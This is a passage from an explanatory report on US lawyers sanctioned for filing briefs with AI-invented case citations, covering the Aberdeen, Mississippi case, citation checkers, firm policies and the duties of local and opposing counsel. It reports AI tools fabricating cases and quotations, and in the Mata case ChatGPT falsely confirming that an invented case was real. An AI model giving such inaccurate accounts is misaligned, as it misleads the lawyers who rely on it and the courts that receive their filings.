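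Better software won't remove the problem of false citations unless its error rate is very low. To keep the chance of a false citation in a 30-citation brief below 1%, the software can produce no more than about one false citation in 3,000. The lowest error rate quoted earlier from Liu and colleagues, 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o, is more than 30 times that.

Checking only the citations that look suspicious is not much safer than checking a random selection. *Harris* would not have looked suspicious, and presumably neither would *Buckner v. Walker*, whose docket number included Aycock's own initials.

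### Software that checks citations

The simplest automatic checkers extract every citation from a draft and look each one up in a database. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a free one. This kind of lookup works well for catching citations whose volume and page lead to no case. It must also compare case names, because a tool that checked only whether a case begins at 243 So. 2d 81 would accept the citation to *Miller*.

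Database citations like *Harris* are likely to cause false alarms. A free archive may lack the decision or its Westlaw number, and the tool will then report a genuine ruling as not found. A lawyer who sees several false alarms may well start to ignore the tool's warnings.

Other checkers use a language model to judge whether a decision supports the sentence that cites it. Demir's 2026 experiment tested models on a similar judgement, though it did not test a product of this kind. A checker with the error rates of Jev, the most cautious model in that test, would raise about eight false alarms in a brief with 30 sound citations and miss three in ten of the misused ones. A good product should do better, since it can also read the cited decision, while Demir's models saw only the passage around the citation. But if a developer adjusts a checker to miss fewer misused citations, it will also flag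 more sound ones.

Using one model to check another helps less than it may appear to. If, for example, a drafting tool got 2% of citations wrong and a second model missed 30% of those errors, 0.6% of citations would still be false after the check, assuming the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The chance of at least one false citation in a 30-citation brief would fall from 45% to about 17%, which is a large improvement but still a poor risk for a document that a lawyer has to sign. The models' mistakes are probably related, because models learn from much of the same text. If one model assigns a high probability to an invented citation, another may do the same.

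The lawyer in *Mata* used ChatGPT both to find cases and to check them. He asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT answered yes. He could have learned that it wasn't by searching a database of court decisions.

Legal databases are also becoming harder to distinguish from AI models. When the judges in *Fletcher* asked Hersh where she had found her versions of the cases, she named six well-known services. Elrod pointed out that two of them, vLex and Casetext (since absorbed into Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel), are generative AI products. A lawyer who uses one of these services to verify a case can end up reading another model's account of it.

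When using citation-checking software, it is safest to look harder at any citation it flags, without taking the lack of a warning as evidence that a citation is sound. An AI tool that opens each decision and displays the relevant passage can save the lawyer a lot of time, but the lawyer still has to read the passage and enough of the surrounding text to know whose words they are.

### Why written policies fail

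Williams's firm had an AI policy that, if followed, would have prevented its false citations. The firm adopted the policy in 2025, after it began using the research software, and made it part of its standard operating procedure. According to the sanctions order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the policy required the firm's lawyers to verify the software's output independently. Williams, a partner, said that most of the professional courses she attended that year had covered AI. She still didn't verify the output, and Aycock later treated that as evidence of bad faith.

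Wilson practiced alone, had no AI policy, and had not taken a course on AI. She told Aycock that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. The other lawyer had both a policy and training, yet both lawyers filed briefs without looking up the cases. Two lawyers are far too few to measure the effect of a policy.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as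 beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

A "verify the output" policy is an instruction. Most of this research comes from settings such as cockpits and control rooms, where people have seconds to act and several things to watch. Lawyers usually have days to write a brief, so the findings may not fully apply to them, and they don't excuse filing false citations. But lawyers face a similar temptation to skip checks. If 2% of citations are false, an average of 49 out of 50 checks will find nothing wrong, and checking soon feels like a waste of time.

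Checking citations may feel even more wasteful to a lawyer who already knows the law. Williams told Aycock that she had not misrepresented any legal propositions, even though the cases she cited for them did not exist. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an Alabama federal court, which had called it "a stroke of pure luck" when real cases happened to support the same points as the invented ones. That court added that leniency on this ground would encourage lawyers who are confident of their conclusions to rely on unverified AI. This is a good reason for a policy to cover every citation, including those for undisputed points.

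Professional guidance already called for checking when the Aberdeen lawyers filed their briefs. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, issued in July 2024, says that lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before they submit it to a court. The amount of checking that competence requires depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work, such as the research software Williams used, may need less, but lawyers must still review its output. The association's opinions are advisory, but state bars and courts often follow them. The Mississippi Bar's Ethics Opinion No. 267, also from 2024, permits lawyers to use generative AI and likewise expects them to verify what it produces.

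Formal Opinion 512 also tells a firm's managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and to train and supervise the people who use it. Williams's firm had a policy and she had been trained, but it seems that no one was in a position to stop a partner from filing a brief she had not checked.

A policy on AI use can also miss lawyers who don't use AI. Ridgeway's firm had such a policy, but she did not use AI, and the false citations reached her in a draft from Wilson. The firm's managing partner, Greer Mallette, later told the Mississippi Free Press that its lawyers face an "absolute requirement" to verify everything in their filings. Such a rule covers more than an AI policy because it applies to every brief the firm files, regardless of who drafted it or whether they used AI.

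A check is also harder to skip if it must leave a record. Before filing, a firm could require a chart like the one Ridgeway gave the court after the order to show cause, with a copy of each decision and the supporting passage marked. A second person would refuse to file the brief without it. The drafter could still fill in the chart carelessly, but could not skip the check just by forgetting it and would have to pretend to have done it.

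Aycock's order to show cause required the four lawyers to supply copies of the cases they had cited. The judge in *Mata* made the same demand in 2023, and the lawyers there filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. Copies of cited cases therefore have to come from a database or a court's own records.

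## Who else should have caught the errors: local counsel and the opposing side

Four lawyers had reason to look up *Miller v. City of Greenville* before Aycock did. Williams cited it in the City's brief for summary judgment, McClinton signed the brief with her, and Wilson and Ridgeway had to answer it for Withers. As far as the record shows, none of them tried to find the case. The City's lawyers also did not tell the court about the two false citations in Withers's opposition.

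### What a second signature certifies

Rule 11 treats a lawyer who only signs a brief like the one who wrote it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.*, a 2025 order about another set of invented cases, Judge Kelly Rankin of the US District Court for the District of Wyoming collected older decisions on signing someone else's work. The US Supreme Court said in 1991 that a signature certifies that the lawyer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Two years earlier it had called this a "nondelegable responsibility", meaning that a lawyer can ask someone else to do the research but remains answerable for it.

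The Fifth Circuit judges a lawyer's inquiry objectively, by what was reasonable at the moment the lawyer signed, so honestly trusting the lead lawyer is no defence for local counsel. A thorough check afterwards doesn't undo the breach, although a judge may take it into account when choosing a penalty.

A second signature helps a judge only if the second lawyer has looked at the brief. If each signer could rely on the other, both might sign without checking anything, as happened with all three Aberdeen briefs.

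Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry, not to be right about everything. Aycock quoted an Oklahoma federal court that had called the obligation "absolute" and said that lawyers could not delegate it to co-counsel, which sounds stricter. The two descriptions are compatible if every signer must make some inquiry of their own, but the amount required depends on the circumstances.

### Local Rule 83.1(d)(3)

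Local counsel in Mississippi have further duties. The U.S. District Courts for the Northern and Southern Districts of Mississippi's *Rule 83.1 Attorneys* calls them "resident attorneys". Paragraph (d)(3) requires the resident attorney:

- to answer to the client and take responsibility for how the case is run in court
- to tell the client if their own judgement about a planned step differs from the out-of-state lawyer's
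- to sign every document filed with the court, unless another resident attorney does so
- to attend and take part in every trial, hearing, conference and deposition

The rule doesn't mention citations, but a lawyer who hasn't read a brief can hardly give the client an independent judgement of it. The rule also makes no exception for the out-of-state lawyer's work.

Magistrate Judge Roy Percy explained the rule's purpose in 2017 in *Lawrence v. Baptist Memorial Hospital–DeSoto*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. His initials also appear in the Withers docket number. A local lawyer had asked Percy to excuse him from depositions because two colleagues from his firm, admitted *pro hac vice*, could handle them. Percy acknowledged the cost of sending extra lawyers but refused. He wrote that, apart from discipline, local counsel attend so that the case follows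 the local rules and the lawyers know what the court expects. He added that the clients could send local counsel alone if they wanted to avoid paying twice.

Percy focused more on local practice than on the quality of legal research. In *Withers*, Aycock described the role of resident attorneys more broadly. She called them "basically the gateway" through which out-of-state lawyers reach Mississippi's courts, and said they must ensure that those lawyers follow ethical as well as procedural rules.

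### Ridgeway and McClinton

The two local lawyers failed in different ways. The table is based on the sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi.

| | Ridgeway, for Withers | McClinton, for the City |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Received Wilson's drafts and discussed their substance with her | Did not know that Williams was filing the two briefs |
| Signature | Authorised it without checking the cases | Had let Williams add it to earlier filings that he had not read |
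| After filing | Did not check the cases until the order to show cause | Received the court's automatic notices but did not review the briefs |
| After the hearing | Reported herself to the Mississippi Bar | Reported himself to the Mississippi Bar |

McClinton's arrangement was the worse of the two because it removed the second reader. He told Aycock that Williams had not acted unreasonably in signing for him, given how they had worked together before. In effect, his permission had come to cover documents he did not know existed. The court's notices gave him another chance to catch the errors. Williams filed the summary judgment brief on 5 November, so McClinton had five weeks to open it, search for *Miller* and ask to correct the brief before Aycock issued her order.

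Ridgeway's failure is more instructive, because she did talk to Wilson about the drafts. Two lawyers can discuss whether an argument is sound without noticing that a case cited for it does not exist. Williams maintained that all her legal propositions were correct, and if she was right, anyone discussing their substance would have found nothing wrong.

Ridgeway's later audit of Withers's filings found more than the two invented cases, so she could catch such errors once she looked. Aycock, who found both local lawyers careless but not dishonest, gave her credit for the audit.

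### The case for relying on the lead lawyer

Williams took sole responsibility in the City's request to file corrected briefs, which said that McClinton had "reasonably relied upon lead counsel's representations". Neither McClinton nor Ridgeway used that excuse at the hearing.

A client who hires an out-of-state lawyer pays that lawyer to do the research. Local counsel often have a smaller job, such as sponsoring the lead lawyer's admission and advising on local procedure, and the client may not want to pay two people to read the same cases. The lead lawyer is also licensed and has signed the same certification. Neither Ridgeway nor McClinton knew that their co-counsel was using AI, so they had no particular reason to suspect a problem.

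Aycock answered that local counsel had signed. She wrote that the case was a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". A private understanding that local counsel will do little cannot change what they certify to the court by signing, and the local rule does not provide for a more limited certification.

The usual division of labour also suited this case poorly. Williams had never had another case in Mississippi, and all six false citations were to Mississippi courts. Knowledge of those courts and their decisions was the main thing McClinton could have added to the City's brief. That knowledge alone might not have been enough to catch a plausible citation like *Harris v. City of Grenada*, but searching for the six names would have cost the clients very little.

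It is less clear how much checking would have been enough. If a lead lawyer sends local counsel a copy of every cited decision with the relevant passages marked, and local counsel reads the important ones, that may well be a reasonable inquiry, even if an error remains in a minor citation. Aycock did not have to decide this, because Ridgeway and McClinton had checked none of the cases.

### The Morgan & Morgan case in Wyoming

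Rankin had faced the same question in *Wadsworth*, a suit against Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes. On 22 January 2025 Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan filed motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. He had asked his firm's AI system to add case law. The motions also carried the electronic signatures of his supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and of local counsel, Taly Goody. Morgan had suggested one point for the motions and Goody had contributed nothing. Apparently neither received a copy before Ayala filed them.

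Morgan and Goody had relied on Ayala's experience. Rankin called Morgan's reliance understandable but fined them $1,000 each, the amount Aycock later chose for Ridgeway and McClinton. Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. Rankin wrote that the question might have been closer if the other two had made some inquiry, but that making none could not be reasonable.

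It was unclear whether Morgan and Goody had given Ayala general permission to sign for them or had merely known that he did so. Rankin thought either could breach Rule 11. He cited a 2023 North Carolina case much like McClinton's, in which a federal judge fined local counsel $2,500 for acting as a "rubber stamp" for a *pro hac vice* lawyer who routinely signed for him. Rankin also cited appeals court decisions from 1986 and 1990, well before generative AI, against lawyers who had left the inquiry to others.

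Part of Rankin's reasoning does not apply to Aberdeen. He thought Morgan and Goody would have noticed something odd if they had simply read the motions, because the false citations gave no page for the supporting passage, and those to unprinted decisions gave a year but no full date. All six Aberdeen citations include a page, and the three database citations have full dates. Ridgeway and McClinton could have read every citation attentively and seen almost nothing wrong, so they needed to look up the cases to catch the errors.

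Goody was also local counsel in only a limited sense. Her firm was in California, and *Wadsworth* was her first and only case in the Wyoming court. A court that admits a visiting lawyer because of such a sponsor gets a second signature but may not get much local knowledge.

### Whether the other side has to check

The defendants in *Wadsworth* noticed the problem sooner than the lawyers who had signed the motions. A week after Ayala filed them, the defendants told the court that he might have used AI. Ayala said he first learned of the problem eight days after that warning, when Rankin issued an order to show cause. The defendants wrongly suggested that at least some of the cases came from ChatGPT. A lawyer who exposes a false citation needs to show only that no such case can be found, and doesn't have to guess which software produced it.

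In Aberdeen the court found the false citations itself. Aycock's order mentions no warning from either side, and all four lawyers learned about the errors in their own briefs from her order of 10 December. Withers's lawyers had the clearest chance to catch an error by the other side, since they had to respond to the City's brief, which cited *Miller*. But Wilson used an AI program to write the response and did not check her own cases, so she probably did not check the City's either. Aycock and her staff may have been the first people to look up any of the six false citations.

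No written rule clearly required the lawyers to check each other's citations. Rule 11 applies to the lawyer who presents a paper, not the one who receives it. *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (Hoffee and Berman, 2026) concludes that Rule 11 would not support sanctions against an opponent who overlooked a false case, unless the opponent repeated the citation in a signed response. The UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* says that lawyers must report serious misconduct by another lawyer if they know of it, but have no general duty to look for it.

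Some lawyers think the duty already exists. April Dawson, a law school dean quoted in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, says representing a client zealously includes reading the cases an opponent relies on. Her argument is persuasive for cases that matter to the outcome, but a brief may cite many others for points nobody disputes. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the same publication that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope".

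The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) points out that checking an opponent's citations costs the client money. Even with software that checks a whole brief, a lawyer must study each supposed error, make sure it isn't a typing mistake and write it up for the court. The post still advises lawyers to run such software on their opponents' briefs, because judges have begun to criticise those who don't.

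| Case | What the opponent missed | The court's response |
|---|---|---|
| *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, federal court in Texas, 2025 | Fictitious citations | Criticism, but no sanction |
| *Nuvola v. Wright*, Minnesota trial court, November 2025 | Non-existent cases; the lawyer admitted he had not reviewed the other side's cases | Called the failure "troubling", but imposed no sanction |
| *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, Aycock, December 2025 | A fictitious citation and a misrepresented case | Told all parties to flag AI misuse in future |
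| *Dec v. Mullin*, federal Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, March 2026 | Two non-existent cases and a made-up quotation | Mild criticism |

Aycock gave her instruction in *Billups* on 19 December 2025, nine days after her order to show cause in *Withers*. It came too late to guide the Aberdeen lawyers, and in June she did not fault any of them for missing the other side's false citations. Lawyers who appear before her now have clear notice that she expects them to check their opponents' citations.

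In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a case with several parties, the appeal judges rebuked two lawyers who had not noticed another lawyer's apparent fabrications. One of the two, who represented the city, said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on the issue that concerned her client. That is normally a sensible way to spend a client's money, but it means a false citation on another party's issue can get past several lawyers unchecked.

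### An opponent who noticed and one who did not

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the winning side may have lost money by missing the errors. Sylvia Noland was appealing the dismissal of her employment claims, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had used ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The defendants' lawyer answered the arguments on their merits and won, but did not mention the fabricated quotations. The judges found them and ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 to the court.

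In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the defendants also asked the California Court of Appeal for their legal fees. The judges refused, noting that the defendants had not alerted them to the false citations and seemed to have learned of them from the court. The defendants had also filed no sworn statement of their fees, a second reason for the refusal that the ABA Journal's account leaves out. The judges might have refused on that ground alone. They separately awarded the defendants the ordinary costs of the appeal.

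Withholding fees gives lawyers a reason to check, but it is an imperfect incentive. The defendants in *Noland* had to answer a frivolous appeal whether or not they noticed the quotations, and denying them fees may have reduced what Mostafavi had to pay. Courts can instead reward lawyers who find errors. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that several courts have ordered lawyers who filed AI errors to pay the fees of the opponents who identified them.

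Derence Fivehouse did catch his opponent's errors while representing himself in a suit against the US Department of Defense over a change to the medicines that its health programme covers. On 23 December 2025 a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, filed a brief opposing his request to add documents to the record. In his reply, Fivehouse pointed out that the brief contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed several decisions.

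These errors were harder to find than the six in Aberdeen because the cited cases were real. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, describes two that took close reading to find. Renfer had quoted the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Dow AgroSciences* as saying that the law gave no "broad right of discovery", but those words do not appear in it. He had also cited pages 295 and 296 of another decision, which ends on page 295.

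Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers checked the brief, found that Fivehouse was right and ordered Renfer to respond. Renfer first blamed a clerical error. He did not admit to using AI until Numbers questioned him under oath in March 2026, and Numbers later reprimanded him publicly. Without Fivehouse's reply, Numbers might not have known to question Renfer.

Fivehouse, who represented himself, is a retired Air Force colonel and a lawyer, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error*. Most people who represent themselves would have more trouble finding a federal appeal decision, reading it and recognising that a government lawyer had misstated it.

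### When each side relies on the other

American courts depend heavily on the two sides to test each other's arguments. Each side has a motive to do so, since exposing a false citation damages the opponent's case, and each has to study the opponent's main arguments anyway. This worked in *Fivehouse*, but it failed in Aberdeen because neither side was checking even its own work. If lawyers on both sides leave the reading of cases to software, nobody has independently checked either brief by the time it reaches the judge.

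Numbers asked what would have happened if nobody had caught Renfer's errors. He pointed out that some judges don't have time to check every citation, and that not every client can pay a lawyer to check each case an opponent cites. A strict duty to check would therefore fall hardest on the poorest clients, who are also least able to absorb the loss of a claim for fees.

A more workable duty would be to confirm that every case the other side cites exists, and to read those that could affect the outcome. The judge in *Nuvola* asked for something close to the first part, a "basic cite-check", which would have been enough in Aberdeen. That check would not have caught Renfer's quotations, but a lawyer who also read the important decisions would have had a good chance of catching them. The lawyer who wrote the brief should still bear most of the blame, because that lawyer chose the citations and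 could have checked them first.

A California dispute over a pet dog shows what can happen when everyone misses the errors. According to the ABA Journal, a man named Torres sought shared custody of the dog, and his former partner's lawyer refused in a letter that cited two fake cases. Torres's lawyer did not notice, and later drafted a proposed order that cited the same two cases. The judge adopted it. When Torres appealed, the higher court agreed that the judge was wrong to rely on the fake cases, but held that Torres could no longer complain about it because his own lawyer had written the order.

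## From the judge's suspicion to findings of fault

Aycock's suspicion began with citations she could not find. These did not yet prove misconduct, since databases have gaps and lawyers mistype numbers. On 10 December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued an order to show cause that gave the lawyers a simple way to clear themselves. The court listed the six citations and required each side to bring two copies of every listed case it had cited. It also warned all four lawyers to be ready to discuss any authority in any of their filings.

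None of the cases existed, so nobody could produce them. Both sides instead asked permission to file corrected briefs and admitted in those requests that the citations came from unverified AI output. On 20 January 2026, Aycock questioned the lawyers in person about who had researched, written and checked the briefs.

### Why Rule 11 requires notice

Neither side had asked for sanctions, so Aycock had to follow the procedure for a judge who acts unprompted. When one side wants a Rule 11 sanction, it must serve the other with a motion describing the specific conduct and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the offending paper in that time, the motion cannot go ahead. In *Elliott v. Tilton*, Judge Robert Parker (1995) of the Fifth Circuit ruled out Rule 11 sanctions because the plaintiffs had filed their motion without serving it first.

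A judge who raises the issue herself doesn't have to offer those 21 days, but she must issue an order to show cause that describes the specific conduct and consider the response before she decides. Because the 21 days didn't apply, the requests to file corrected briefs came too late to prevent a sanction, although they could still affect its size. If Wilson had looked up *Miller* and served a Rule 11 motion about it, Williams could have defeated the motion by withdrawing the citation within 21 days.

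A lawyer also needs to know which accusation to answer. In the Fifth Circuit's *Thornton v. General Motors Corporation* (1998), a trial judge had ordered a lawyer, Berney Strauss, to produce evidence for his client's claim to $10 million in punitive damages. The judge then punished him instead for failing to investigate the claim before filing it. Strauss had reasonably prepared a defence to only the first accusation. The appeal judges threw out the sanctions, which included a two-year suspension from practice in that court.

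The order of events matters too. In *Marlin v. Moody National Bank*, Judge Rhesa Hawkins Barksdale (2008) vacated an award of about $640,000 that a trial judge had imposed while deciding the case. The trial judge had announced that the plaintiffs would pay, then asked the defendants for their costs, and only afterwards held a hearing. Barksdale told the trial judge to begin again with an order to show cause.

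Judges must also give fair warning when they use their inherent power. In *Williams v. Biomedical Research Foundation of Northwest Louisiana* (2022), a Fifth Circuit case unrelated to Kathryn Williams, a lawyer had emailed a judge's clerk to complain about a slow ruling. At a hearing on other matters, the judge called the email "smartass" and punished the lawyer within minutes. The Fifth Circuit vacated the sanction because the lawyer had no time to prepare a response. It added that a chance to respond in writing is usually enough.

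Aycock gave the four lawyers more than that minimum. Her order identified each false citation and the brief that contained it, and cited Rule 11, the local rules and the court's inherent authority as possible grounds. The lawyers had 41 days before they had to answer in court.

But the order did not mention bad faith. A lawyer challenging the result might point out that the 2022 decision treated bad faith as the kind of ambiguous question that calls for specific notice. The argument is not very strong, because the lawyers should have known from Aycock's reference to inherent authority that their state of mind was at issue.

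### The two tests

Aycock had to apply a different test under each source of power. The table shows how each test works in the Fifth Circuit when a judge acts on her own initiative.

| | Rule 11 | Inherent power |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the lawyer make a reasonable inquiry before signing? | Did the lawyer abuse the court's process in bad faith? |
| Honest belief that the brief was accurate | No defence | Usually a defence, if the judge believes it |
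| Conduct that counts | What the lawyer had done by the moment of signing | Any abuse of the process, including misleading answers given later |
| Available sanctions | A penalty payable to the court, or a non-monetary order short of suspension | A wider range, including suspension |

The finding of bad faith mattered because Rule 11 has limits. The Fifth Circuit said in *Thornton* that even with proper notice, a judge acting unprompted could not have used Rule 11 to suspend Strauss or make him pay the other side's fees. A judge who thinks a lawyer deserves more than a reprimand should refer the matter to the disciplinary authorities. Aycock eventually barred Wilson and Williams from her court for two years, as long as Strauss's suspension, and cited her inherent power as well as Rule 11. Those bars would be hard to defend without a valid finding of bad faith.

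The finding must also be explicit, or at least obvious from the record. Parker held in *Elliott*, which also dealt with Rule 11, that a judge could not use inherent power without a specific finding of bad faith. The Fifth Circuit (2014) drew the same contrast in a dispute over $7,500 in fees. A judge acting on their own initiative needed an order to show cause under Rule 11, but a specific finding of bad faith to use inherent power.

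Aycock readily found that all four had breached Rule 11. Any reasonable inquiry includes looking up a case before citing it, and none of them had done so. In the City's request to file corrected briefs, Williams had denied breaking the rule, but she dropped that denial at the hearing.

Judge Jesse Furman explained in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen* (2024) that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires subjective bad faith even for Rule 11 sanctions when the judge raises the matter, because such a sanction resembles punishment for contempt of court. Aycock found Ridgeway and McClinton negligent but not in bad faith, so under that rule she could not have fined them on her own initiative.

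### *Fletcher v. Experian*

Aycock relied heavily on *Fletcher*, which the Fifth Circuit decided on 18 February 2026, between her hearing and her ruling. Hersh's law firm had appealed against an order to pay about $33,000 of its opponents' legal fees for suing without a proper investigation. The judges vacated the order in January, at least for the time being, but by then Hersh's reply brief had created a new problem.

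On 18 December 2025 the judges had sent Hersh a list of the 21 errors they had found in the brief. Most concerned court decisions, but two were about the dispute itself. The brief quoted a concession that an opponent had not made in those words. It also stated that nobody had formally served a Rule 11 motion on her side, although the same opponent had served one at least 21 days before filing it.

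Hersh's answers made her position worse. She first wrote that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges found this impossible to believe and sent more questions. Hersh then admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. When the judges asked how she had verified the brief, she described no steps, so they concluded that she had taken none. She also could not explain how a free legal website might have led her to misstate the facts of her own case.

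Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod found that AI had written a substantial part of the brief, and perhaps all of it. She thought Hersh had probably used AI again for her response to the order to show cause. A Texas judge had already found in June 2025 that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, but chose not to fine her. The Fifth Circuit ordered her to pay $2,500. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

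Elrod also dealt with lawyers who say they did not know the risk of using AI to write a brief without checking it. If ignorance had ever been an excuse, she wrote, "it is certainly no longer so". Aycock quoted this passage against Wilson, but Wilson had filed her brief by 10 December 2025, at least ten weeks before *Fletcher*, and under Rule 11 courts judge a filing only as of the moment of signing. Aycock also had an earlier authority. On 29 October 2025, a week before the City asked for summary judgment, a federal court in Texas had called the pitfalls of AI "well-established".

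*Fletcher* is also weaker support for a finding of bad faith than it may seem. Elrod called a brief full of fabricated quotations an abuse of the judicial process, which a court can sanction under its inherent power. But she also relied on an appeals rule that covers conduct unbecoming a lawyer, and on Hersh's evasions. She never expressly found that Hersh had acted in bad faith, and she did not need to decide whether failing to check AI output is enough on its own.

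### Wilson's account, and *In re Wise*

Wilson told Aycock that she had not known AI could invent cases, that she did not even know what a hallucinated case was, and that the order to show cause had shocked her. Nothing in the sanctions order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi directly contradicts her, and Aycock cited no training, firm policy or earlier warning that had told Wilson about the risk. Aycock disbelieved her because so many lawyers had already got into trouble in the same way, and found that Wilson "knew, or reasonably should have known" of the danger.

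No court had sanctioned Wilson for misusing AI before the hearing, and she was open about where the errors came from. Both facts counted in her favour, but Aycock thought others outweighed them. Wilson had written several defective filings, which made a pattern, and her false citations had helped to prevent a decision on summary judgment. She also earned little or no credit for correcting the record, because Ridgeway had organised the audit of Withers's filings and was the only one to sign the request to correct them.

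Wilson then did it again. On 16 and 18 March 2026, less than two months after she apologised to Aycock, she filed two papers written with AI in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from collecting debts, and a creditor had asked for an exception. Wilson, who represented the debtor, opposed the request. Judge John Kolwe (2026), in *In re Troylond Malon Wise*, described three errors that she admitted:

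- *In re Garcia*, which she cited without any reference, did not support the precise point she cited it for.
- Her reference for *In re Buttermilk Towne LLC* led to no opinion at all.
- The Louisiana statute she cited as section 9:5774 does not exist.

On 20 March, Kolwe ordered her to explain herself, and she admitted everything three days later. She supplied what she said was the correct reference for *Buttermilk*, but conceded that the decision did not apply to her argument. She also filed a corrected brief, but Kolwe struck it and the two originals from the record because he had already considered her arguments and granted the creditor's request.

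Kolwe fined Wilson $2,750 and barred her from other cases in that bankruptcy court until she paid and completed six hours of in-person training on AI. He called this lenient and gave her prompt admissions as one reason for the leniency. His order does not mention Aycock's hearing, so he may not have known that Wilson had made similar admissions there two months earlier. Aycock later directed that he receive a copy of her order. The Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* dates the Louisiana sanction to March, but Kolwe signed his order on 9 April.

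Aycock wrote that she could not consider Wilson's conduct in another court after the hearing when she chose Wilson's sanctions, but she did conclude that Wilson's January apology had not been sincere. A less damning explanation is that Wilson meant the apology and then went back to an old habit under pressure of work. Either way, Wilson must have known the risk by March. Her conduct that month is poor evidence of what she knew in November. If anything, it suggests that a lawyer can know the risk and still fail to check.

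### Williams's account, and the missing conflict

Aycock had much better evidence of what Williams knew, including her firm's verification policy, her courses on AI and her initial statement that the software did not cover Mississippi. Aycock found that Williams had used the software despite knowing of this gap, and treated her later, different account as an attempt to deflect attention from it.

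The finding about the software depends on which account was true. If Williams misspoke the first time, she may have had some reason to expect the software to provide Mississippi cases. The finding about the policy does not depend on what the software covered, because Williams had an instruction to check its output and did not follow it.

Williams also misstated her availability for the hearing. Aycock had first set it for 6 January, and Williams asked to appear by video or to postpone it, saying she had to appear in another federal court. Aycock postponed the hearing briefly and asked for proof. Williams sent papers about a scheduling conference in a New Jersey case, *Marinesi v. United Airlines*. That conference was by video and set for three and a half hours before the Mississippi hearing, so she could have joined it from Mississippi.

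Aycock checked the New Jersey record and found that the court there had postponed the conference on 8 December, two days before she issued her own order, so Williams had never had that conflict. Aycock found that Williams had been untruthful and had breached her duties to the court. The order does not record Williams explaining that she had missed the notice of postponement, though she may have missed it.

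Aycock did not take this into account when she chose Williams's sanctions, because Williams first heard the accusation at the hearing. That was sensible, since the Fifth Circuit had repeated in the 2022 email case that giving someone a chance to defend themselves "on the spot" does not satisfy due process.

### Correct law and invented cases

After conceding that she had broken Rule 11, Williams still emphasised that her statements of law were correct. The wording of the rule gives this argument some support, because it refers to "legal contentions" and does not expressly mention citations. If Williams described Mississippi law correctly, she could argue that her contentions rested on existing law even though the cases she cited did not exist.

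But the rule also requires a reasonable inquiry, and Williams could not have read cases that do not exist. A lawyer who guesses the law correctly and cites a made-up authority still hasn't researched it. Hersh's brief, for example, cited a real Fifth Circuit decision for an invented sentence about the need for notice and a hearing before sanctions. *Thornton* and *Marlin* show that the general point was sound, but a judge who looked for that sentence in the cited decision would have wasted her time.

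The passage that Aycock quoted against Williams comes from *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prisons. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, had used ChatGPT to add authorities to two defence motions, and Johnson's lawyers exposed five bad citations. Butler Snow asked for a modest sanction and pointed out that its corrected briefs supported the same legal points.

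The judge refused to show any leniency for this "stroke of pure luck", partly because doing so would encourage confident lawyers to skip their checks, and partly because the real authorities did nothing to undo the waste and harm that the false ones had already caused. Johnson's lawyers had spent time exposing the false authorities, and the judge had searched for each one, held a hearing and delayed other work.

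This is a convincing reason not to reduce a sanction, but it does not quite settle Williams's original point. Aycock cited the passage as rejecting the idea that a filing cannot breach Rule 11 if it states the law correctly. But the Alabama judge was discussing the size of a sanction, and had already decided that Rule 11 did not apply because it excludes motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Aycock had better support in a Texas decision she quoted elsewhere, which held that a lawyer who submits fake cases has plainly not read them and has therefore violated Rule 11.

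Berman, in *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition*, notes that Aycock treated Williams's insistence as an aggravating factor. Aycock had called it irrelevant, but later counted it as an attempt to minimise the violation. She did not decide whether Williams's statements of law were correct. The City's request to file corrected briefs became moot when Aycock removed the lawyers, so the court never tested the replacement authorities. Wilson's experience with *Buttermilk* is a reason for caution about them, since her replacement citation did not help her.

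### Whether "should have known" is bad faith

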